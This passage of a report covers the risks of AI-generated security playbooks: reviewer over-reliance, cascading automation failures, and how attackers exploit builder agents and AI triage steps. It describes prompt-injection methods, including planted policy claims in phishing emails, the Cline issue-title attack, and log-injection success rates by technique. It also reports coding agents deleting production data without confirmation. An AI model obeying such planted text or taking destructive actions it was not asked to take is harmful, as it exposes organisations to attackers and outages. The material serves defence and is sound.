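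The evidence of automation bias is weaker for experts who do their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on realistic tasks, and studies with similar designs that did find bias found a much weaker effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than members of the public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjusting for factors such as age and trust in AI. An engineer who writes playbooks for a living is probably a much better reviewer than experiments with the public suggest.

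Builder agents also attract playbook authors who aren't engineers, which Microsoft and Google both present as an advantage. If a junior analyst without a software background is also the reviewer, the review consists of reading the agent's documentation and diagram.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people tend to accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions from an AI without verifying them. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A flow diagram helps someone who can't read Python understand the playbook, but it doesn't make the playbook easier for them to check.

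That analyst can still judge the plan and the list of accounts from the replay, while an engineer reads the code. Another remedy from the same research is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. A reviewer could write down which requests the playbook needs and which accounts it should never touch before opening the agent's version.

None of these studies tested reviewers against an author who was hiding something. Deliberate deception is harder to find than an honest mistake, because a malicious author can make a selector that skips one account look like an ordinary exception. Microsoft's "likely" is plausible for a playbook that openly sends data to an unknown address, but has little support for anything subtler.

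### When there is more code than people can read

The best evidence on review volume comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, or proposed code changes.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
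|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment. Yet neither the share of changes that developers later reverted nor two measures of follow-up bug fixes rose.

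The stable share of reverts is evidence against the idea that less human review quickly leads to a collapse in quality, but a SOC can learn less from it than it might seem. When output grows, a stable share still means more reverts, and He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times. Each faulty playbook can lock people out, so the number of them matters to a SOC. Developers also revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a playbook that quietly fails to disable an attacker's account may never be reverted. Reverting a faulty playbook does not re-enable the accounts it disabled.

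He et al. warn that counting reverts misses defects and incidents, and that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label more often to safer changes. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, and nobody in it reviewed security playbooks.

Open-source projects also tend to review AI-written changes less, but the pattern is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For changes from people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed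 most changes that people wrote with AI without explicit review, and that changes from people who didn't own the code went through with less scrutiny than those from core members.

The main danger is that nobody reviews AI-written code at all, since people who do review it seem to work harder than they do on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

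A SOC should be able to avoid this more easily than a software company. Sentinel allows at most 100 generated playbooks, so a second engineer can realistically read every one that includes a containment action. Frequent small edits are the greater threat, because each can change who loses access, and few people read the tenth edit as carefully as the first version.

### Review by a second AI model

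A second model can read every version of a playbook within minutes. It can list each request that changes something, compare the code with the original instructions, and look for missing error handling. It can also point a human reader to suspicious lines, though it may point to the wrong ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

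The second model has blind spots that it may share with the first. Like the builder agent, it has no information about the two John Does or the payroll account unless someone supplies it. If the request is ambiguous, both models may well misinterpret it in the same way.

The overlap between the faults that the engineer and the model miss matters more than either reviewer's individual score. Suppose the engineer misses 30% of faults and the model misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 6% of faults get past both. If the engineer misses everything the model misses, 20% get past both, and the engineer's review adds nothing to the model's. A team can measure the overlap by planting known faults in copies of its playbooks and recording which reviewer finds each one.

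The team can also keep the second model from adopting the first one's assumptions. *Trusting the Tool* applies research on human over-reliance to AI code auditors, and its experiments include independent verification and having the model commit to a judgement first. For a playbook, the second model would get the request, the code and some sample alerts, but not the builder agent's documentation. Before seeing the approved plan, it would list the accounts and systems the code can change. A model from another developer is also less likely to repeat the same mistakes, though it still could.

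Some checks don't need a model. A short script can flag every new request that isn't a GET, and can block activation if the list of such requests has changed since an engineer last approved it. The script can't check whether a selector is right, but it will flag a new non-GET request no matter how persuasive the explanation for it is.

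## How one wrong playbook spreads damage through a network

A playbook's blast radius is the set of accounts, machines and services it can affect if it goes wrong. A fault in the account-disabling playbook harms one person if the playbook runs once. The harm grows when many alerts trigger the playbook, when other playbooks reuse its results, or when it disables the accounts of the people who could undo the damage.

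The real incidents in this section involved older kinds of automation, and no builder agent caused any of them. They are still relevant because a playbook runs as ordinary automation whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### One rule applied to many alerts

According to Microsoft, a single automation rule in Sentinel can connect a playbook to every detection rule an organisation has, "including any future rules". Microsoft's example is a harmless playbook that opens a ticket in an outside system. If a team connects a playbook that disables accounts the same way, a detection rule that a colleague writes next month could lock people out on its first day.

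A rule can also start to cover more incidents without the team editing it. When a customer moves to the Defender portal, Microsoft removes the condition that limits an automation rule to incidents from one product. A rule that the team had restricted to Sentinel then also runs on incidents from Defender XDR, Microsoft's system for detecting attacks on computers, email and accounts. The team can prevent this by naming a specific detection rule in the conditions.

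A single incident can affect many accounts too. Microsoft explains that when a user selects an alert property in a traditional Logic Apps playbook, the editor automatically creates a loop over every alert in the incident. A playbook that disables one account in a test with one alert will therefore disable 30 if Sentinel later merges alerts about 30 people into one incident. These loops run in parallel by default, according to Microsoft's connector documentation, so an analyst has little chance to stop the playbook after the first few accounts.

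AT&T Cybersecurity's *Stories from the SOC* series describes what happened when a standing rule was applied to an unexpected alert. A customer's server ran SentinelOne, a product that detects and stops malicious software, under a "Protect" policy that let it act without human approval. One evening SentinelOne rated a program on the server as malicious, then killed and quarantined it. The customer noticed the next morning. The program was critical to the customer's business and had run on the server for months.

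AT&T's analysts couldn't explain why the rating had changed, because SentinelOne's logic is proprietary. They suggested that an update to the program or the detection model could have caused it. A playbook connected to a vendor's alerts is vulnerable to the same kind of unexplained change, since the vendor can change what raises an alert at any time.

### A wrong value passed to later steps

Most playbook steps accept the result of an earlier step without checking it. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an AI agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the damage with further actions based on it. An ordinary playbook can do the same, and it can't change course unless its author included a step to check earlier results.

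After shubham8agar reported leftover placeholder text, a Google employee suggested checking that the output contains an opening brace, which marks structured data, before using it. This check catches a missing result, but not a lookup that returns john.doerr's record instead of john.doe's, because both records are valid.

Some checks work on one alert and fail on the next. According to Google Cloud's *Use flows in playbooks*, the "contains" operator searches for part of a text if a field holds one item. If the field holds a list, it looks for an item that matches exactly. Suppose the author tries to protect service accounts, which programs use to sign in, by skipping any name that contains "svc-":

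```
one user:    "svc-payroll" contains "svc-"                  # true, so skip
two users:   ["svc-payroll", "john.doe"] contains "svc-"    # false, so continue
```

In the second case, the playbook goes on to disable both accounts. A test with a one-user alert would have passed.

A value can also be right when the automation checks it but wrong by the time the automation acts on it. This happened in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DNS records tell programs the network address of a service.

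One component wrote plans for these records, and three copies of a second component, called Enactors, applied them. The failure took four steps:

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up of old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
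4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Each step was reasonable given the information the component had. An approval gate can create a similar delay in a playbook. If an administrator approves disabling an account three hours after the lookup, an analyst may have already cleared the alert. The playbook should therefore repeat the lookup just before it acts.

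### One playbook calling another

Teams often split large playbooks into smaller ones that call each other. Palo Alto Networks' *IOC Enrichment and Blocking* describes a playbook that looks up the reputation of web addresses, files and other possible signs of an attack, then blocks the malicious ones through five smaller playbooks for domains, email addresses, files, IP addresses and URLs. All five depend on the same reputation score. If the score for the company's file-sharing service is wrong, the playbook could block its domain, IP address and URLs, and someone would have to undo each block separately.

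A playbook called by another playbook may also have more power than its author intended. According to Splunk, a called playbook in Splunk SOAR runs under the caller's identity, even if it has its own identity setting. A team could give a small playbook a read-only identity and test it safely, but that restriction would no longer apply when a playbook with administrator rights called it.

Called playbooks can also interfere with each other when Splunk's Synchronous switch is off, because they then run in parallel. Splunk's *Write better playbooks by following these guidelines* warns that consistent data is harder to guarantee when different playbooks use the same variables or objects at once. For example, one playbook could overwrite the account name that another is about to use.

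Running playbooks in sequence doesn't always solve this. When a traditional Microsoft Sentinel automation rule runs several playbooks in order, Sentinel starts the next action after two minutes even if the current playbook hasn't finished. Suppose the first playbook checks whether an employee is travelling and, if so, tags the incident, and the second disables the account unless it finds the tag. If the travel system takes three minutes to respond, the second playbook disables a travelling employee's account before the first can add the tag.

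### A fault copied from a shared template

Google's platform lets teams build a sequence of steps once, as a block, and use it in many playbooks. An adoption guide on Google Cloud's community site gives a containment block as one example. If such a block looks up accounts by display name, every playbook that uses it can disable the wrong account when two people share a name.

A shared block is also easier to repair, because one correction fixes every playbook that uses it. Google Cloud's *Method*, a page of its programming reference, documents a request that lists those playbooks. A builder agent that writes each playbook from scratch could repeat the same faulty lookup in ten of them. Because there is no shared block to correct or list of affected playbooks, an engineer who finds a fault in one generated playbook should search the others for the same line.

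A fault in a shared template caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which protects individual computers, receives frequent configuration files from the company. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a template for these files defined 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, a new file required a real comparison in that field, so the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

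The tests had used wildcards in the 21st field too. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company relied partly on the template's original testing and on the success of the four files it had released since March. But none of those files tested the faulty field, so their success was no evidence that it worked. Similarly, a block that has worked in 20 playbooks can fail in the next if that playbook is the first to use one of the block's optional fields.

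CrowdStrike hadn't released the file in stages, so the fault reached customers worldwide before anyone could react. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the fault affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

### An action that triggers its own playbook

A playbook can loop if its actions create the event that starts it. Sentinel's traditional automation rules can run on incident updates, which include new comments and tags. A playbook that starts on any update and adds a comment could therefore keep restarting itself. Microsoft's "Updated by" condition lets a team exclude changes made by playbooks or other rules.

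More specific triggers can also misfire. In *Automation rule for triggering logic apps*, varchas (2023) described a rule that ran a playbook when an incident received the tag `create_ticket`. Another forum user, GBushey, replied that a rule that only checks whether the tag is present will run again whenever any tag changes. If the playbook adds a tag, it could trigger itself again and open another ticket.

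In the Defender portal, if an incident changes several times within five to ten minutes, Sentinel receives only the latest change. That would slow such a loop to about 6 to 12 runs an hour, but it could also make the "Updated by" condition unreliable. If an analyst raises an incident's severity and a playbook comments on it a minute later, Sentinel may receive only the playbook's change, and the rule would miss the analyst's.

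Microsoft's generated playbooks start only on alerts, so a comment alone shouldn't restart them. But after a playbook disables an employee's account, the employee's phone and laptop may keep trying to sign in. A detection rule that counts those failures could raise another alert and restart the playbook, but not every rule counts them. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* looks for the lockout error that follows repeated failed sign-ins, so a disabled account shouldn't set it off.

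The AWS outage included such a loop. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across servers, and automatic health checks remove the ones that seem faulty. On the morning of 20 October, the checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. AWS says healthy equipment failed one check, left service, passed the next and came back. The constant changes overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. The connection errors ended after engineers turned off the automatic failover.

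A protective action also created false alerts at Microsoft in April 2025. The company had mistakenly logged some users' sign-in tokens and cancelled them as a precaution. Microsoft said the clean-up "inadvertently generated alerts" that users' credentials might have leaked. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes finding their own account blocked on a Saturday morning, and other organisations reported several blocked accounts. Microsoft confirmed the false alerts in an email quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*.

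The blocked accounts didn't cause more clean-ups, so this wasn't a complete loop, but it shows how the next automated system can treat a sensible security step as an attack. A playbook that cancels sessions or resets passwords in bulk could set off a SOC's own alerts in the same way.

### Losing the accounts and links needed for repair

To reverse a containment action, someone needs a working account with the right permissions and a connection to the affected system, and a playbook can remove both. If it disables the only identity administrator on duty, nobody on that shift can re-enable the other accounts. If it isolates the server that handles remote access, an engineer at home can't connect to undo the isolation.

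At AWS, deleting the live plan left the DNS automation unable to apply new plans. Engineers had to fix it by hand, but the failure had also disabled some of their internal tools. AWS says temporary fixes restored the most important tools by 1:15 a.m., almost an hour and a half after the outage began, and this "unblocked further recovery". Many customers couldn't sign in to the AWS console during that time, and they couldn't open support cases until 2:40 a.m.

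Repairing the effects of a fault can take much longer than stopping it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't restart those that had already crashed. The number of Windows sensors online didn't return to about 99% of its level from the week before the incident until 29 July. Similarly, switching off a faulty playbook prevents new lockouts but doesn't undo existing ones.

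It helps if users who are locked out can restore their own access without an administrator. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros did this by resetting their own password, after which Entra ID treated the risk as resolved. An employee whose account a playbook has disabled can't do this, because someone else has to re-enable the account first. Before activating a playbook, a team should list the accounts and systems it would need to reverse the playbook's actions, and confirm that the playbook can't affect them.

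### Stop or skip when a step fails

When a step fails, Google's platform can stop the playbook or skip to the next step. Stopping is the default, and Google Cloud calls it "a crucial safety mechanism" that keeps the playbook from continuing with incomplete or incorrect data. Skipping suits enrichment steps where the data may not exist.

Neither setting is safe for every step. In the account-disabling playbook, the effects would be:

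| Failed step | Stop | Skip | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3, look up the account | No account changes, but the alert may wait unnoticed | The condition in line 4 has to use missing data or placeholder text | Stop, after alerting an analyst |
| Line 5, disable the account | The account stays on, with no ticket or message | The ticket and message may report an action that never happened | Send a message that the account is still on |
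| Line 6, open a ticket | The account is off, but the security team gets no message | The message still goes out | Skip, and mention the missing ticket in the message |

Stopping is safest before the containment action, when nothing has changed yet. After that action, the playbook should normally continue, because the remaining steps tell people what happened. Using one setting for every step will therefore be wrong for some of them.

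Google's documentation also describes using a condition to create a separate branch for failures. The condition only responds to the failure of an action whose results it uses. If it checks the result of the account lookup, it won't detect that the disable step failed. The playbook's author has to add a condition that uses the disable step's result.

Automatic retries don't cover every failure either. Google Cloud's *Increase Playbook resilience with automatic retries* describes settings for the number of attempts, the delay between them, and whether the playbook stops or skips the step if they all fail. But the platform doesn't retry after a timeout, and if the action itself reports the timeout, the playbook continues. An author who chooses "stop" for a directory lookup should therefore test it with a slow directory, since the playbook may continue without the account's details.

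Retries can also prolong an outage. After DynamoDB recovered, the system that manages AWS's rental servers had to reconnect to many machines. The attempts took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue, and the system made no progress. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. A SOC could have the same problem on a smaller scale if hundreds of playbook runs all retry their requests to a ticketing system that is just recovering.

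None of these settings helps when a step succeeds but returns the wrong answer. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, and the site blocked legitimate customers. In a playbook, a lookup that returns the wrong person also counts as a success, so the playbook continues with the wrong result.

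### Playbooks that close real alerts

An employee whose account is wrongly disabled will usually complain within hours, but nobody has a reason to complain when a playbook closes an alert about a real attack. The SOC's queue looks healthier because it is shorter, and the attacker keeps access until another alert or an audit reveals the mistake.

A playbook's error handling can spread the damage. Google lets authors choose which branch a condition follows when it can't get a result from an earlier action, and the example in its instructions uses a branch called "not risky". Suppose a phishing playbook checks each link with a reputation service and closes alerts in that branch. If the service goes down overnight, the playbook treats every link as not risky and closes every alert, including the real ones. The fallback branch should send alerts to an analyst instead.

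AI steps, such as the automatic closure in Google's sample workflow, add another way for damage to spread. The retry setting for Google's triage agent applies only if the agent itself fails, not if one of its tools does. If a malware lookup fails, the agent could therefore reach a verdict without the lookup's results. A team should test whether the agent's confidence drops when this happens.

Deliberate suppression rules can also outlast their purpose. Microsoft suggests closing incidents automatically during penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack the organisation's systems. Unless the team sets an expiry date, such a rule keeps closing matching incidents after the test ends, when the attacks could be real.

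### An invented example: a change of VPN provider

This example uses an invented company and invented numbers. The company has 5,000 employees with one account each, and it uses the seven-line playbook to respond to "impossible travel" alerts. These fire when an account signs in from two places so far apart that nobody could have travelled between them in time. The playbook has no approval gate, list of exceptions or cap on its actions.

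The alert fires 40 times a day, and 90% of the alerts are false. The playbook therefore wrongly disables up to 36 accounts a day, or fewer if several alerts name the same person. At that maximum, the average employee would lose access between two and three times a year, and a help desk that needs ten minutes per case would spend six hours a day restoring access. The other four alerts are real, which gives the SOC a reason to keep the playbook running.

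One Monday at nine, the company switches to a new VPN provider whose servers are in another country. A virtual private network (VPN) routes employees' connections through the provider's servers, so Entra ID records the servers' location instead of the employees'. People who signed in from home at 8:55 seem to be abroad at 9:01, and the detection rule raises 1,200 false alerts in ten minutes.

If each alert names a different account, the playbook disables 24% of the company's accounts. On an ordinary schedule, that many false lockouts would take 33 days. Alerts arrive at two a second and each run takes 30 seconds, so about 60 runs are in progress at any moment. If automation rules start ten minutes late, as they can in the Defender portal, all 1,200 alerts will have arrived before the first employee loses access.

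A technical rate limit might not slow the playbook much. Microsoft says its Sentinel connector for traditional playbooks allows 600 calls a minute per connection. Commenting on one incident for each alert would need only 120.

**Staff** lose email, chat and any other system that uses the company's sign-in. They have to phone for support because the ticketing site uses the same sign-in. In a SOC with ten analysts, two or three would be locked out too if the alerts hit every department equally.

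Disabling service accounts can cause problems that appear later. Suppose 15 of the 1,200 accounts belong to programs that connect through the VPN. One runs payroll at two in the morning, so people don't notice its failure until Tuesday, when few will link it to the VPN. Another belongs to a relay program that passes the playbook's tickets to ServiceNow. If the playbook disables that account after four minutes, the remaining 720 runs can't open tickets. If the ticketing step is set to stop the run when it fails, each of those runs disables an account without sending a message. If the step is set to skip, the messages still go out.

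Handling each case individually would take the help desk 200 hours, which is a full working week for five people. One of those five is probably locked out too. The playbook has also opened 480 tickets, which may make the one about payroll hard to find.

A script could re-enable the accounts much faster, but the team has to switch off the playbook first. Otherwise, people who get their accounts back reconnect through the VPN, trigger new alerts and lose access again. The script also needs a reliable list of accounts. If it re-enables every account the playbook disabled that day, it may return several to attackers, since some of the day's ordinary alerts are real. The tickets cover only part of the list, so the team would have to use the directory's logs.

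The SOC will probably leave the playbook off until it has fixed the rule. AWS similarly disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could add protections. While the playbook is off, the four real alerts a day have to wait for an analyst.

### Reported damage from AI agents

The widest count of harm by AI agents in this report comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security software. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) examined 7,246 public incident records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from sources including the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and practitioners' reports. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, reviewed the results by hand, and verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system directly harmed a company's production systems without any attacker involved.

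Deleted data and code made up the largest group of severe cases. Almost all of these involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without confirmation, as at PocketOS. The collection also includes an AWS outage of about 13 hours, which Halamish and Tokarev attribute to an internal agent. The October 2025 outage, which AWS traced to its DNS automation, was a separate event.

The 188 cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic cases and probably undercounts failures that leave no trace. A playbook that wrongly closes real alerts would be easy to miss. Their subtotals are also inconsistent, with 65 cases of deletion and 19 of financial harm in the text but 69 and 10 in the chart.

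Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents gaining more freedom to act. More users and more press attention could explain some of the rise. They also say their five recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but they report no test of this, and Cyera benefits if readers believe it. Requiring approval for irreversible actions is still sensible advice, given how many of the cases involved deletion.

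None of their examples is a security playbook. **There appears to be no published account of an outage caused by an AI-written playbook.** Public reports of trouble with response automation tend to cover outages of the platform itself. Abnormal Security's *Security Orchestration and Automation Response Service Disruption* (2025), for example, warned customers of delays or failures in their automated workflows.

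The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that generated playbooks are safe. Microsoft's generator left its trial period only in 2026, and companies have little reason to publicise locking out their own staff. When they investigate, they may record that a playbook was faulty without recording that a builder agent wrote it.

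## How attackers can exploit generated playbooks

An attacker benefits if the account-disabling playbook skips an account they have taken over, which keeps them logged in, or if it disables the accounts of the people who respond to attacks, which gives them more time. Attackers can cause either result by planting text for the builder agent or an AI step to read, by staging false alarms, or by breaking into the platform that runs the playbook.

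### Planted text while the agent writes

Prompt injection means planting text in data that an AI agent reads, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has to infer which is which.

A builder agent reads more than the author's request, and outsiders can influence some of it:

| What the agent reads | Who can influence it | Safer choice |
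|---|---|---|
| The author's request | The author, and anyone whose text the author pastes in | Describe emails and tickets instead of pasting them |
| Past alerts and incidents | Attackers, who choose some of the user names, web addresses and email text in them | An invented alert with the same fields |
| Tickets | Anyone who can open one | Fixed fields such as category and priority, without the free-text description |
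| API documentation | The vendor, or on a community page almost anyone | The vendor's own pages, or a saved copy |

Suppose an author asks the agent to automate the response to last week's phishing incident, and one of the phishing emails says that company policy exempts a certain group of accounts from security measures. If the agent relies on this claim, it may write an exception for those accounts into the playbook. A reviewer could easily mistake the exception for a sensible precaution, since good playbooks have lists of exceptions. As long as the playbook is in use, it will not act against an attacker who controls one of the exempted accounts.

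Bertram notes that Sentinel's generator asks the user's permission before it fetches documentation. The user can refuse an unfamiliar website, but may approve a page without reading it. Microsoft tested Sentinel's AI features for "indirect jailbreak" (instructions hidden in data) but has published no results. Requiring a person to activate each playbook helps only if that person notices the fault an attacker has planted.

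Attackers have already used prompt injection against Cline, the coding agent inside Microsoft's generator, but they targeted Cline's own software project, not Microsoft's product. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an account from the grith.ai blog. Someone hid an instruction in the title of an issue, a public bug report or request, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI bot that sorted new issues followed the instruction, and the attacker ended up with the token for publishing new versions of Cline. For the next eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to their system. There were about 4,000 downloads, possibly to fewer than 4,000 machines.

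The bot's workflow didn't have access to the publishing token. Willison (2026), a software developer, explains that this workflow shared a file cache with the one that published releases, so tampered files could pass between them. A playbook can provide a similar path, because the builder agent's code will run with a credential for disabling accounts after activation, even if the agent itself has none.

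The best defence is to keep untrusted text away from the agent while it writes. If the agent needs an example from a real incident, the team can keep the field names and replace the values. Any untrusted text that has to stay should go in a clearly marked block with an instruction to treat it only as data, though a model may still follow instructions inside the block.

Reviewers should also compare the code with the author's original request rather than with the approved plan, which the agent may have written after reading the planted text. Every exception in the code should match something the author asked for, and every outgoing request should go to the address in an approved Integration Profile. An exception nobody requested may be a useful suggestion from the agent, but someone has to find out where it came from before keeping it.

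### Planted text while a playbook runs

An AI step reads new text on every run, so each alert gives an attacker another chance to influence it with planted text. In Google's example of a triage agent, the agent's verdict determines whether the playbook isolates a machine, blocks a user or closes the alert. Changing that verdict could hide a real attack or lock out an innocent employee.

Logs are a convenient place for such text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers write many log fields themselves, including the web addresses they request and the user names they try. One request can carry both an attack and the text meant to disguise it. The attacker doesn't need an account, because the victim's systems record the request anyway.

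Pandey and Bhujang measured how well prompt injection through log entries works on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They created sets of 200 artificial log entries and planted text in the 120 that recorded attacks. The model had to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. An injection succeeded if, for example, the model called an attack benign, left it out of the summary or recommended no action.

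The comparison covered four setups. The first had no defence. The second put each field inside tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the fourth used the tags and limited the model to a few fixed answers.

| Setup | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
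| Tags | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Tags and filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

These averages make the defences look better than they are, because two of the four kinds of planted text almost never worked and an attacker would choose the other two. The ineffective kinds were text made to look encoded and blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. False claims of authority and fake markers that imitated the end of the log succeeded about half the time with no defence and slightly less than a quarter of the time with fixed answers, averaged over the three tasks.

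Adding a defence also sometimes made attacks more likely to succeed. When the model classified entries, tags cut the success rate of false claims of authority from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed answers to the tags raised it to 33%. Fixed answers restrict what the model can write, but only after it has read the false claim. A team should therefore test the exact combination it plans to use.

Summaries need particular care if a later step or a tired analyst relies on them. With no defence, fake markers succeeded in 96% of summaries, but the model rarely labelled those attacks explicitly as benign. Instead, it omitted them, played them down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a check for explicit benign labels alone would have missed nearly all of them.

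How much a given success rate matters depends on whether the attacker needs every attempt to work or only one. Suppose planted text works 24% of the time and an attack raises five alerts. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of hiding all five is 0.24⁵, or less than 0.1%. But if the attacker needs only one success, such as getting one employee blocked, the chance is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. In practice the outcomes are probably related, since text that works once may well work again, and this would raise the chance of hiding all five alerts.

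The percentages don't describe the models of late 2026. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research, which predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92% of the time in classification with no defence, but none succeeded against the real model. Results in this field evidently go out of date quickly. The study also left out agents that can search logs or take actions, which Pandey and Bhujang expect to be more exposed, and it didn't test whether planted text can make a harmless entry look malicious. No published work appears to measure how often planted text changes the playbooks that builder agents write.

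Given this uncertainty, an AI step shouldn't be able to close an alert on its verdict alone. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields behind any benign verdict and recommend inaction only when software can check the evidence. For example, if the model reports that a file in a malware alert is an approved company program, ordinary code can look up the file's hash in the company's list of approved programs and send the alert to an analyst if the hash isn't there.

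### Why fixed code resists planted instructions

The seven-line playbook has no AI step, so it can't follow an instruction in an alert. If an attacker types an instruction into the user-name field, line 3 searches the directory for an account with that name and shouldn't find one.

Because the playbook is rigid, it also repeats any fault that planted text introduced earlier. If the builder agent wrote an exception for the attacker's account, the playbook applies it on every run without consulting a cautious model that might reject it.

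Fixed code can still mishandle hostile text in older ways. Line 3 puts the user's name into a web address, where characters such as slashes and question marks have special meanings. A name that contains them could change which request the playbook sends. The code should therefore check the value against a strict format before using it:

```
name = alert.user_principal_name
if name is not <letters, digits, dots or hyphens>@contoso.com:
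    tell an analyst and stop
account = look up name, encoded for use in a web address
if the account's sign-in name is not the same as name:
    tell an analyst and stop
```

The format lists the permitted characters, which is safer than trying to list every dangerous one. It will reject some real names, such as those with apostrophes, and the team can then extend it. The last check catches a lookup that returns someone else's account.

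A format check can establish that john.doe@contoso.com is a properly written account name, but not that the account did anything suspicious. An attacker who wants to lock John Doe out can pass the check by supplying that name.

### False alarms staged to lock out the victim's staff

If a playbook disables accounts automatically, an attacker can disable them without administrator rights by triggering the right alert. Some alerts take little access to trigger. For example, anyone who knows an employee's sign-in name may be able to trigger an alert for repeated failed sign-ins. If the playbook responds to such alerts, an outsider can choose which employees it locks out.

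In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a research paper for the SANS Institute, Enriquez (2026) tested this idea on Microsoft's automatic attack disruption. This feature of the Defender products combines signals from computers, accounts, email and applications to identify what an attacker seems to control, then contains it through actions such as disabling users and isolating devices. It isn't a builder agent and doesn't run playbooks that customers write, but it is relevant to generated playbooks because both can restrict an account without human approval.

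Enriquez built a test network with 18 users and imitated an intruder working by hand under several of their identities. Once the activity passed Defender's confidence thresholds, the automated response disabled all 18 accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for a company's internal network. Disabling the local domain administrator's account left the domain inaccessible (quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, 2026).

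CSO Online links this risk to device isolation, a feature Microsoft was then previewing. But the harm it describes came from disabling accounts, which is a separate action, so customers can't avoid the problem just by leaving device isolation off.

A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" and even minutes of extra access for an attacker can do serious harm. The spokesperson also said that customers can adjust automation for groups of devices, exclude particular users, devices or IP addresses, and reverse any action. The ability to reverse actions is less reassuring in Enriquez's case, because the administrator who might have reversed them was also locked out.

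According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender takes containment actions at a confidence level of 99% or higher, measured as the precision of its detectors on production data. By that measure, at most about one detection in 100 is false. But the figure describes ordinary use, where few people are trying to set off the detectors. In the test, someone was imitating an intruder under those identities, so the detections may have counted as correct. Precision also doesn't measure whether disabling every account, including the administrator's, does more harm than the attack.

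The test is one demonstration in a small laboratory, so it doesn't show how often this could happen in a company of 5,000 people. An attacker who can act under many identities already has considerable access, and disabling some of those accounts might be the right response. Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for the security company Horizon3.ai and also used Defender in a laboratory, describe such products as black boxes that make vendor-specific decisions. The result might therefore differ with other settings or another vendor's product.

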